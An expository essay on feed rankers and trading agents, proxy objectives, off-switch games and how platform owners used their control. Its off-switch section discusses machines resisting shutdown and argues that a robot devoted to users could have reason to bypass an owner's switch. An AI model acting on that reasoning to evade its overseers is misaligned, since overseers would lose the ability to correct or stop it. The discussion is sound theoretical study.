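# Who should be able to override a deployed optimiser: its owner, its users or the public

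## What an override is and who can hold one

A deployed optimiser is a software system in live use that chooses actions to raise a measured score. One example is the program that orders posts on a social media feed, which favours posts that people are likely to click, watch or answer. Another is a trading agent, which buys and sells securities to raise its returns. An override replaces what such a system would have done with what a person or public body has decided. The company that runs the system can hold an override (an owner override), as can the person the system serves (a user override) or a regulator, court or legislature (a public override). The usefulness of each override depends on which parts of the system its holder can control.

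### How a feed ranker chooses

X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of the code behind its For You feed several times since March 2023, so its ranker is a convenient example.

When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a post through the 2025 version of the code and put the pool at some 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers whose posts match the user's past interests and interactions. Filters drop anything older than 48 hours and anything the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The default model in the 2025 code made 15 such predictions per post. A weighted sum turns them into one number:

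score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … and so on for every predicted action

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives three of the weights that X published in 2023, which were 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. For example, a model might predict that a user will like a joke with probability 0.20, repost it with probability 0.05 and reply with probability 0.01, while the probabilities for a provocative question are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03. The joke scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.285 and the question scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.44, so the question appears higher in the feed. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the joke would score 0.20 and the question 0.185, so the joke would appear higher even though the model's predictions had not changed.

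Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the 2026 code, the weight for reporting a post is −234. The formula multiplies this weight by the chance that a given viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny, and does not count reports already made. The popular reading that one report wipes out 468 likes is therefore wrong.

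The system then multiplies each post's score by a few factors. In the 2025 code, a reply written by someone the user does not follow keeps only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, of its score under the default settings. The system shows the top posts, mixed with advertisements, and records how the user reacts. Those reactions become training data for the next round of predictions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this loop as compounding even small distortions over time. Part of the problem is that users can react only to what the system has shown them, so it gets no evidence that anyone would have wanted a post it never showed.

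Li and Gao usefully separate prediction from judgment in this pipeline. Better data can improve forecasts of how a user will react, but the platform decides how much a reply is worth compared with a like, and it can easily change that decision.

### Proxy objectives, and one that changed

Companies that run feeds want revenue, returning users and perhaps some civic good, but these goals don't determine which post a ranker should show a given person at a given moment. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, attributes the appeal of engagement to the feedback it gives on every post. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time and comments. It serves as a proxy objective, a measurable score that the system works to raise and that stands in for what people want from it.

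In March 2012, YouTube changed the proxy it used to recommend videos. Its system had picked suggested videos by the number of clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a television programme by how many people had briefly landed on it while channel-surfing, and announced that time watched would count for much more from the following week. A later YouTube post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, said the old rule had rewarded videos that attracted clicks and then lost their viewers. The new target was the length of the whole viewing session, including the videos a person went on to watch afterwards. YouTube has since said that views immediately fell by 20 per cent when it brought watch time into its recommendations, but it kept the change.

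Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two accounts of whose interests the new proxy served, drawn from the literature and YouTube's own statements. One is that watch time was a better sign that a video had delivered what its title promised. The other is that long sessions lead to advertising in a way that clicks do not. Both can be true, and YouTube's own post mentioned both happier viewers and more revenue for its partners. The change did not settle what viewers value. YouTube later conceded that not all watch time is equal, since people stay up late watching videos they regret, and it began to survey viewers about which videos had been worth their time. Its help pages now name long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal.

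A system has a misspecified objective when maximising its proxy produces results that the people affected would reject. Clickbait under the click rule is one example. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* gives a measured example from Twitter, where users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them. In the same study, ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but risked strengthening echo chambers, so a replacement proxy can have its own faults.

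### The trading loop

A trading agent runs a similar loop with fewer parts. It reads market data and forms a signal, such as an estimate that a share will rise over the next minute. It turns the signal into an order with a quantity and a price, which it sends through a broker to an exchange. The exchange matches the order with someone willing to take the other side, which is called a fill. An agent that buys 1,000 shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.03 makes $30, or $20 after $10 in fees. This profit is the agent's score. The result feeds back into the model that produces the next signal. The agent's orders also nudge the prices it reads next, much as a ranker's choices affect the clicks it learns from.

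Profit is a proxy too. A client wants returns at a level of risk she can live with, and everyone else in the market wants prices they can rely on. A score made only of profit counts neither. (Trading firms often add penalties for risk to the score, which moves it closer to what the client wants and does nothing for the rest of the market.)

A robo-adviser, which invests on behalf of retail clients, has users in the sense that a feed does, but a firm that trades its own money does not. The robo-adviser gives each client a questionnaire, assigns her to a risk category, and buys and rebalances a standard portfolio for that category.

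### Control, principals and four kinds of override

A system is controllable if some party can stop, correct or retune it and the system complies. This definition doesn't specify who that party is. A feed ranker like X's is highly controllable because it cannot resist an engineer who edits its settings, but a user who dislikes the feed may find nothing she can edit.

A principal is a party whose instructions the system must follow, either because engineers built it that way or because the law requires it. One system can have several principals, and they can disagree. Some parties look like principals but have little control over the system. Gamba and colleagues describe audits of commercial robo-advisers, from roughly 2018 to 2020, in which clients' answers to some questions had no observable effect on their risk category. A client answering such a question holds a nominal override, which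 exists on paper or on screen but barely changes what the system does.

Much of the confusion about overrides comes from using one word for four acts. The first is stopping the whole system, so that the feed goes blank or falls back to newest-first order, or the agent sends no more orders. The second is blocking a single output, such as one post or one trade, while the rest keeps running. The third is changing the weights, which alters what the system aims at from then on. The fourth is leaving the service, which ends the system's dealings only with the person who leaves. The table shows who has the technical means to do each of these.

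| Act | On a centrally hosted feed | On a trading system |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | The company, on its own servers | The firm; the broker, by refusing its orders; the exchange, by cutting its access |
| Blocking one output | The company, with a filter; the user, in her own feed, where the company provides a button | The firm, by cancelling an order before the fill; the broker or exchange, by rejecting it |
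| Changing the weights | The company; the user only through settings that the company provides | The firm; the client only through choices that the firm offers, such as a risk level |
| Leaving the service | The user | The client, by withdrawing her money |

No public body appears in the table because none directly controls the system. A court can order a company to take down a post and a regulator can order a firm to stop trading, but the company's engineers usually have to carry out the order. That makes a public override slower than an owner's, and it works only as well as the public body can check that the company has obeyed.

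The two columns differ because the systems run on different parties' machines. A feed runs entirely on the company's computers, from gathering candidates to recording clicks. A trading agent's orders must pass through machines owned by a broker and an exchange. Either can halt the agent without the firm's help, for instance with a kill switch, a control that immediately cancels open orders and blocks new ones. Neither can change the agent's objective. The broker and the exchange each have a stop right, the right to forbid or halt something without choosing what replaces it. The firm has both a stop right and a steering right, the right to choose what the system aims at or does.

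Changing the weights has the widest effect of any override and is the hardest for outsiders to see. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 code, all with a default value of zero. X set the real values outside the published code while the system ran, and could set them differently for different groups of users. Readers of the code could therefore learn which reactions the system predicted, but not which of them raised a post's ranking. X had disclosed more in 2023, when it published its engagement formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* says this was the first time a major social media platform had done so.

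Steering also includes changing the structure of the ranking formula as well as its weights. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker as a simulation, calibrated it on posts from the 2024 US election, and tested whether any of 2,083 sets of weights would reduce the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sources. About 74 per cent of the sets shifted exposure towards low-credibility sources relative to high-credibility ones. Changing the formula's structure worked better. They scaled down a post's whole score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes, which take more effort than a like, and at a high threshold the low-credibility share of exposure fell by about 8 per cent. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from a simulation that judges posts by their source, not by whether they are true. Still, the results suggest that a party allowed to adjust only the weights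 might hold a weaker override than it appears to.

Blocking one output can also steer later ones, but only if the owner allows it. YouTube says viewers can remove a recommended video and clear or pause their watch history. Each of these actions changes the data the system uses, but the viewer does not control the model that determines how much the next recommendations change.

Leaving is the only thing a feed's users can do that requires nothing from the company except a way to close the account, and they can stop opening the app without closing it. But leaving protects only the person who leaves, and only from direct contact with the feed. Someone who quits still lives among people who read it. A saver who has never used a trading agent has no service to leave, but her pension fund may buy shares at prices that such agents have moved.

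### The remedy and the objection

One proposed remedy for misspecified objectives is to keep the systems correctable. Nobody can write down everything people want from a feed or a fund, so some proxies will turn out wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. On this view, designers should make sure that somebody can halt the system or change its target if a proxy proves wrong, and that the system will not interfere. Researchers have studied the last condition with the off-switch game, a formal model in which a machine decides whether to let a person turn it off.

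The objection is that it matters who can make the correction. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that companies tune their feeds to raise session length, engagement and return visits because these measures represent attention that they can sell to advertisers. Such a company can correct its ranker but may not want to, because the results its users would reject can be the ones that make it money. The users who want the correction may have only a button that hides one post at a time. If so, control helps only when the party holding it wants the harm to stop.

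## Why control by an owner who profits from the proxy does not remove the harm

Part of the case for correctable systems rests on a mathematical result about when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. The result assumes that the person who can switch the machine off is also the person whose welfare is at stake. On a commercial feed these are usually different people, and changing the assumption can reverse the result.

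### The off-switch game

A machine cannot achieve its goal once it is off, so one that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes removing that reason by designing the machine to work for a particular person while remaining unsure what she wants.

The game has one human and one robot. The robot can take an action worth u to the human, where a negative u means harm. It does not know u, but it has beliefs about how likely each value is, and its goal is to make the human's payoff as high as possible. It has three options:

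- Acting at once is worth the average of u, written E[u].
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring means announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

In the basic version, the human knows u and allows the action only if u is positive. Deferring therefore yields u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(u,0)].

Suppose the robot believes an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would hurt her. Deferring to such a human is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt her.

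The advantage of deferring depends on a link between the human's decision and u. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring in the example would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Poor judgment also weakens the link. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

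Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it is crucial that the human decides based on what each option is worth *to her*, so the person who holds the switch also receives the payoff that counts. They leave the case of a second human to future work. They consider a designer who builds the robot for unknown customers, but he only has to decide how uncertain to make it and has no profit of his own at stake.

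Later work has mostly kept to a single human. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot and the human can disagree, but only about what is good for that human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also models one robot and one human. The guarantee in *Human Control* (2023) covers the person who gives the shutdown instructions. Carey and Everitt proved that a machine avoids harming this user if it follows her instructions and does not improperly influence them.

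The best-known dispute about this approach is whether the machine would defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an uncertain machine might resist shutdown, go on learning what people want, and then act on its own conclusions. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of his debate with Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, openly sets aside the fact that there is more than one human. A feed ranker presents the opposite difficulty, because its engineers already control it and the important question is whose instructions they follow.

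Paul Christiano argued for machines that accept correction from an overseer. Wei Dai noted that the argument mentioned only one human, and Christiano agreed that such a machine helps its end user only if the overseer has suitable motives. He gave the example of a Google engineer as the overseer and a visitor to Google's site as the user, and he expected the engineer's imperfect motives to limit how well the machine served the visitor. Dai doubted that "corrigible", the usual term for a machine that accepts correction, applied in the visitor's case, since Google was unlikely to let her modify its system or shut it down.

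### When the owner holds the switch

A small extension of the game, which is not in the paper, illustrates how much depends on the overseer's motives. An action is still worth u to users, but an owner now holds the switch. The owner gets v from the action and allows it only when v is positive. Suppose u and v are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation r. When r is 1, the two parties' interests coincide, and when r is −1, the owner gains exactly what users lose.

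For variables like these, u splits into a part that moves with v and a remainder z that averages zero whatever v is:

u = r × v + z

Users receive u when v is positive and 0 otherwise. The remainder averages out, which leaves r times the average of the same quantity for the owner:

value to users = r × E[max(v,0)]

For a standard normal variable,

E[max(v,0)] = ∫₀^∞ v × (1/√(2π)) × exp(−v²/2) dv = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

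Owner control is therefore worth r/√(2π), or about 0.4r, to users. If r is 1, they gain 0.40, the same as if they held the switch themselves. If r is 0, they gain nothing, and if r is −0.5, they lose 0.20. A machine that nobody could stop would be worth 0 to them, since u averages 0. So when r is negative, owner control is worse for users than no control, because the owner tends to allow the actions that hurt them and block the ones that help.

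Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed beliefs, deferring can be the robot's best choice only if the person at the switch is, on average, more likely to allow an action the more it is worth to the human the robot serves. An owner whose interests oppose the users' does not meet this condition, so a robot devoted to users would have a reason to bypass the owner's switch. Good intentions in the machine would therefore not be enough to make it safe to control.

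The formula also shows that owner control can help users even if the owner doesn't want to stop the harm, so the usual objection is a little too strong. If r is only 0.2, owner control is still worth 0.08 to users, because profit and welfare move in the same direction slightly more often than not.

This result depends on the assumption that u averages 0. If the average action were worth 0.4 to users, an unsupervised machine would give them 0.4 per action. An owner who blocked half of all actions would then need an r of about 0.5 to give users as much.

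### Three ways to run a feed

An owner usually chooses among policies, not single actions. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of ranking a feed. Each number is a gain or loss relative to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. "Others" are people affected by what the feed's users read, whether or not they use the feed.

| Policy | Owner | User | Others |
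|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chronological feed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: maximum engagement | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| B: balanced | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C: what users ask for | 2 | 3 | −4 |

An owner who considers only its own gain picks A. It has complete control of the ranker and could return to the chronological feed at any time, which would spare users a loss of 1 and others a loss of 3. It doesn't, because it would lose 5 itself. Users would pick C, the worst policy for everyone else. If a unit of gain counts equally whoever receives it, B has the highest total, at 5 against 1 for each of the other two rankings, but neither the owner nor the users would pick it.

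If the owner must pay t for each unit of harm to others, its payoff from A falls to 5 − 3t and its payoff from C to 2 − 4t, while its payoff from B stays at 3. The owner then prefers B to A when t exceeds 2/3. At t = 1, for example, its payoff is 2 from A and 3 from B. A charge only for harm to the feed's own users would need to exceed 2 per unit to have the same effect, because A harms them less.

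### Why the choice falls to the owner

Economists call the power to pick A a residual control right, which is a right to decide something a contract leaves open. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on these rights in the 1980s. No contract can cover every situation, so somebody must have authority over the situations it omits. In their theory, the owner of an asset has that authority.

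The theory also addresses who should own an asset. People make many decisions that no contract can specify, such as how much effort to put into improving a product. They put in less effort if they expect someone else to take the gains. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises the result that joint profit is highest when the asset belongs to the party whose uncontracted decisions affect that profit most.

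A feed's terms of service do not state how much a reply should count compared with a like. The company owns the servers and the code, so it sets the number. The theory partly supports this arrangement, since engineers and investors probably do more than any single user to determine what a feed earns. But its test of an ownership arrangement is the joint profit of the parties to the deal. Somebody who suffers because of posts that other people read is not a party, so the calculation leaves out her loss of 3 under policy A.

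Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to machines by comparing a reward function, the formula that scores a machine's behaviour, to a contract meant to state in advance what the machine should do in every situation. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

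Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest borrowing a standard solution from economics, which is to sell the firm to the agent so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. "Selling" Facebook to its news feed would mean giving the algorithm the broad set of values that Facebook cares about because its users, advertisers and others do. But a company has this reason to care about a harm only if the harm also affects the company. When Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, they observe, the insult probably hurt the company with consumers, investors, advertisers and its own employees, so Google had its own reasons to fix it. A company may never be affected by a harm that is spread thinly across many people who cannot trace it to a ranking formula.

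### What users say they want

The example assumes that maximum engagement leaves users worse off. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested something close to this on Twitter in February 2023, in the study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of the 806 users they recruited, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see others like it.

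Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed increased time spent on the platform, so it did well on the company's measure of success even though users gave its political tweets lower ratings.

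Users mildly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, and the disagreement was about political content, so this finding is narrower than the claim that engagement ranking makes users worse off. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally, and the researchers asked them about a snapshot of their feeds. The findings would fit a positive r for most of what a ranker does and a negative r for politics, but the study did not measure the owner's payoff, so it cannot give a value for r.

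The same data offer some evidence that policy C causes a loss to others. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by her own answers. The new feed contained less hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from her political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed. The study also did not measure harm to anyone outside the sample. Still, a feed that gives people what they ask for can keep content that others object to.

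More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared the labels with the values users stated for themselves. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

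Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats, on average, replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, yet under the weights X published in 2023 a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Arguing with a post may therefore lead the ranker to show a user more posts she will argue with. Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test. A person can also sensibly want to read views she rejects, so a post's conflict with her values is weaker evidence of harm than her saying that she did not want to see it.

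### Whether the divergence pays

If ignoring users' wishes cost the owner money, an owner in control would eventually stop ignoring them. Advertising income gives the owner a reason to prefer a ranking that keeps people scrolling, but the owner also needs those people to still be using the service next year.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so they can spend long sessions on content that gives them very little. The platform makes a series of changes that each raise engagement, until users abruptly quit and the proxy has failed both them and the owner. In the three-policy example, an owner who expected later departures under A to cost it more than 2 would already prefer B.

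Some evidence suggests that real platforms face a milder version of this. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts. Facebook has acknowledged that chasing clicks can damage longer-term engagement, and YouTube gave up some views when it began optimising for watch time. Policy A may therefore be less profitable than its immediate returns suggest, though Milli and colleagues call the early results far from conclusive.

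Retention can correct only part of the problem, because it makes the owner attend to users who might leave, and people who don't use the product can't leave it. Their loss under A could be 30 instead of 3 without changing the owner's best choice. Taking a long view would not rule out C either, since C could keep users content for years while others lose 4. Competition for loyal users may therefore give users more of what they want and do little for anyone else. An owner that expects to sell the company soon may not even wait for the benefits of retention.

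### Errors and conflicts of interest

The word "misspecified" covers two situations that call for different remedies. The first is an error, where the owner would change the system if it knew what the system was doing. The second is a conflict of interest, where the owner knows and would keep the system as it is because the harmful behaviour is profitable.

OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle through targets that gave points without finishing the race. This was purely an error, since nobody wanted the result or gained from it. Knight Capital, a trading firm, likewise had every reason to stop the faulty software that lost the firm's own money in 2012. An owner override is a good remedy for errors like these, and often the best one, because the owner has the data and can act quickly.

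Better design can also reduce errors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an example from the economics of pay. If a school rewards teachers for test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so the school sometimes does better to weaken the reward. Likewise, the owner of a feed who wants lasting satisfaction but can measure clicks more easily might reduce the weight on clicks.

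When the owner has a conflict of interest, better information does not change its choice. Suppose a bug in policy A changes its payoffs to −1 for the owner, −2 for users and −3 for others. When the owner finds and fixes the bug, users gain 1 and others gain nothing. The owner stops there because its own payoff is back at 5 and, from its point of view, the system works.

Russell blurs this distinction in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), where he told a US Senate subcommittee that the objectives machines pursue are "provided by us" and gave the example of telling a navigation app our destination. The person who gives the app a destination is also the person who travels, but on a feed the company sets the objective and users live with the results.

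The same gap appears in his warnings about content selection. Computing's *Social media* reports his claim, in the BBC's Reith Lectures, that a feed algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to increase its own reward. The idea is that a more predictable user is easier to supply with things she will click on. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes rewarding the system for the clicks it would expect from users with their *original* opinions, so that changing their opinions does not increase its reward. That would remove the algorithm's incentive to change opinions if the click predictions excluded the effects of changed opinions. But the owner has to choose to install this fix, and would give up any extra clicks that changing opinions brings in.

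Most real cases mix error and conflict. Milli and colleagues name two obstacles to ranking by what users say they want. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so they are harder for a model to predict, and companies that sell advertising want people to stay longer. Even if engineers solved the prediction problem, those companies would still want people to stay longer.

Outsiders cannot easily tell from a feed whether its ranking reflects an error or a conflict of interest, because either can produce the same result. A company with a conflict of interest also has a reason to call it an error. Its explanation is less informative than what it does once it knows of a harm and has a workable fix that would reduce engagement.

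### What the owner's control is still good for

The strongest reply to the objection is that everyone else's control depends on the owner's, whether a user presses a button or a court issues an order. If the owner could not alter its ranker, the charge of t in the three-policy example would raise money but would not stop policy A.

The same is true in the extended off-switch game. If an owner's payoff, v, has a correlation of −0.5 with users' welfare, u, the owner's control of the switch lowers users' welfare by 0.20. Suppose a regulator makes the owner pay 1 for every unit of welfare that users lose and pays it 1 for every unit they gain. The owner's payoff becomes v + u, which has a correlation of +0.5 with u, and its control of the same switch now raises users' welfare by 0.20. A machine that nobody could stop would be worth 0 to users with or without the regulation, because no incentive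 could change what it does.

So controllability is worth building even when the owner has the wrong motives, provided somebody can change what the owner gains from using it. That condition is hard to meet, because the regulator in the example has to know u, and real regulators don't have figures for what users and others lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A regulator that can order changes to a feed but cannot see the feed's weights or measure its effects has mostly formal authority.

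Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why outside institutions can achieve more than the terms of a contract suggest. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will still walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. A feed ranker is like the robot, but the company that runs it is like the worker, because courts, customers and employees can penalise it for harms that its terms of service don't mention, though only if they can trace those harms to the feed.

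## What platform owners have done with the control they had

Leaked documents, news reports and company announcements record what several owners did when reducing harm meant losing engagement or revenue. In the most informative cases, the company had already tested a change that reduced the harm and knew roughly how much engagement or revenue it would lose, so a refusal was an informed decision.

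### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rebuild its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes the points the company used to measure success. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

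A furious comment could earn as many points as a friendly one. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, had a hit that year with a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If none of the shares had text and every comment counted as significant, the post earned 65,000 + 480,000 = 545,000 points before multipliers, as many as 545,000 likes would have earned. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the new ranking put his staff under pressure to make bad content. (He had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018.)

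Facebook's data scientists wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, and that the team attributed this to a change to Facebook's algorithm.

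The data scientists traced part of the problem to a ranking term called downstream MSI, which raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. According to her memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

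Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, replied that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company has a team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook. The company also went further on politics than the 2020 memo suggests. Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president of integrity, writes in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company began phasing out the reshare predictions for political and social posts in late 2019 and had not brought them back. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It therefore corrected the ranker for the topics that drew the most public criticism, and was much slower to do so elsewhere.

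### One fix at two strengths

Another Facebook experiment comes closer to a controlled test of the objection, because one team tried the same kind of fix at two strengths. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how the company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts with large audiences. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and the ranker moved those posts down.

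The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left a greater number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

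In the earlier three-policy example, this owner is moving from A towards B and stopping when the move starts to hurt its own interests. Still, calling a post bad for the world is a judgment about its effect on everyone, and some of these users may have been happy to read such posts. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the New York Times had no authority over such decisions.

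### A limit on lost revenue

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also runs a system that chooses advertisements. Advertisers bid for space in an auction, and the system tries to match ads to each user's interests, so someone who clicks on a fraudulent ad is likely to see more of them. Horwitz (2025), reporting for Reuters from internal documents, found that Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

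Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans those it rates at 95 per cent or more. Likely scammers below that threshold have to pay more to win an auction, which Meta calls a penalty bid. The higher price keeps some scam ads off the platform, and Meta recovers part of the lost income by earning more from the scam ads it still sells, which it couldn't do if it banned the advertisers. Stone said tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

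According to a document from February 2025, Meta's anti-scam team was not to take actions in the first half of that year that would lose the company more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Another document, from November 2024, put Meta's income from scam ads with a higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. The team would therefore have reached its limit after removing less than 4 per cent of that income, and probably sooner, because the limit also counted income lost from honest advertisers blocked by mistake.

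Stone said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. The documents show that Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. Meta was using its control to reduce the harm, but it let the effect on revenue determine how fast it did so.

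Meta's business in China shows how much faster the company could move. Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on Meta's ads in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. At 2024 sales, that ten-point cut was worth about $1.8 billion a year. A document from late 2024 says the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and a follow-up from Zuckerberg. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said.

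### Emergency measures and political costs

Some refusals had reasons other than money. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared 63 temporary measures, which staff called "break the glass" measures, to slow the spread of harmful posts. One gave more weight to a secret score for the quality of each news publisher's journalism, which normally had only a minor effect on ranking. Zuckerberg agreed to this change several days after the vote. Roose and colleagues reported that CNN and NPR became more visible and that highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible.

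Some Facebook employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. Facebook withdrew the change in December and told the New York Times that it had always been temporary. Nobody outside the company knows how much keeping it would have reduced engagement.

The measures may have had a large effect while they lasted. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used data from Meta on views of over a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of views was about 24 per cent lower between election day and early March 2021 than in the rest of the study period. The researchers could not tie the fall to particular measures because Meta has not published the timing or effects of most of them. The fall lasted well beyond the December withdrawal, so the publisher score cannot explain all of it.

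Their finding complicates the result of a well-known experiment from the same autumn, which found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in Facebook's ranked feed than in a chronological one. The paper reporting the experiment did not mention that emergency measures were changing the ranked feed during the study. Some of the apparent benefit of ordinary ranking may therefore have come from changes that Facebook later withdrew. The researchers who ran the experiment stand by their results.

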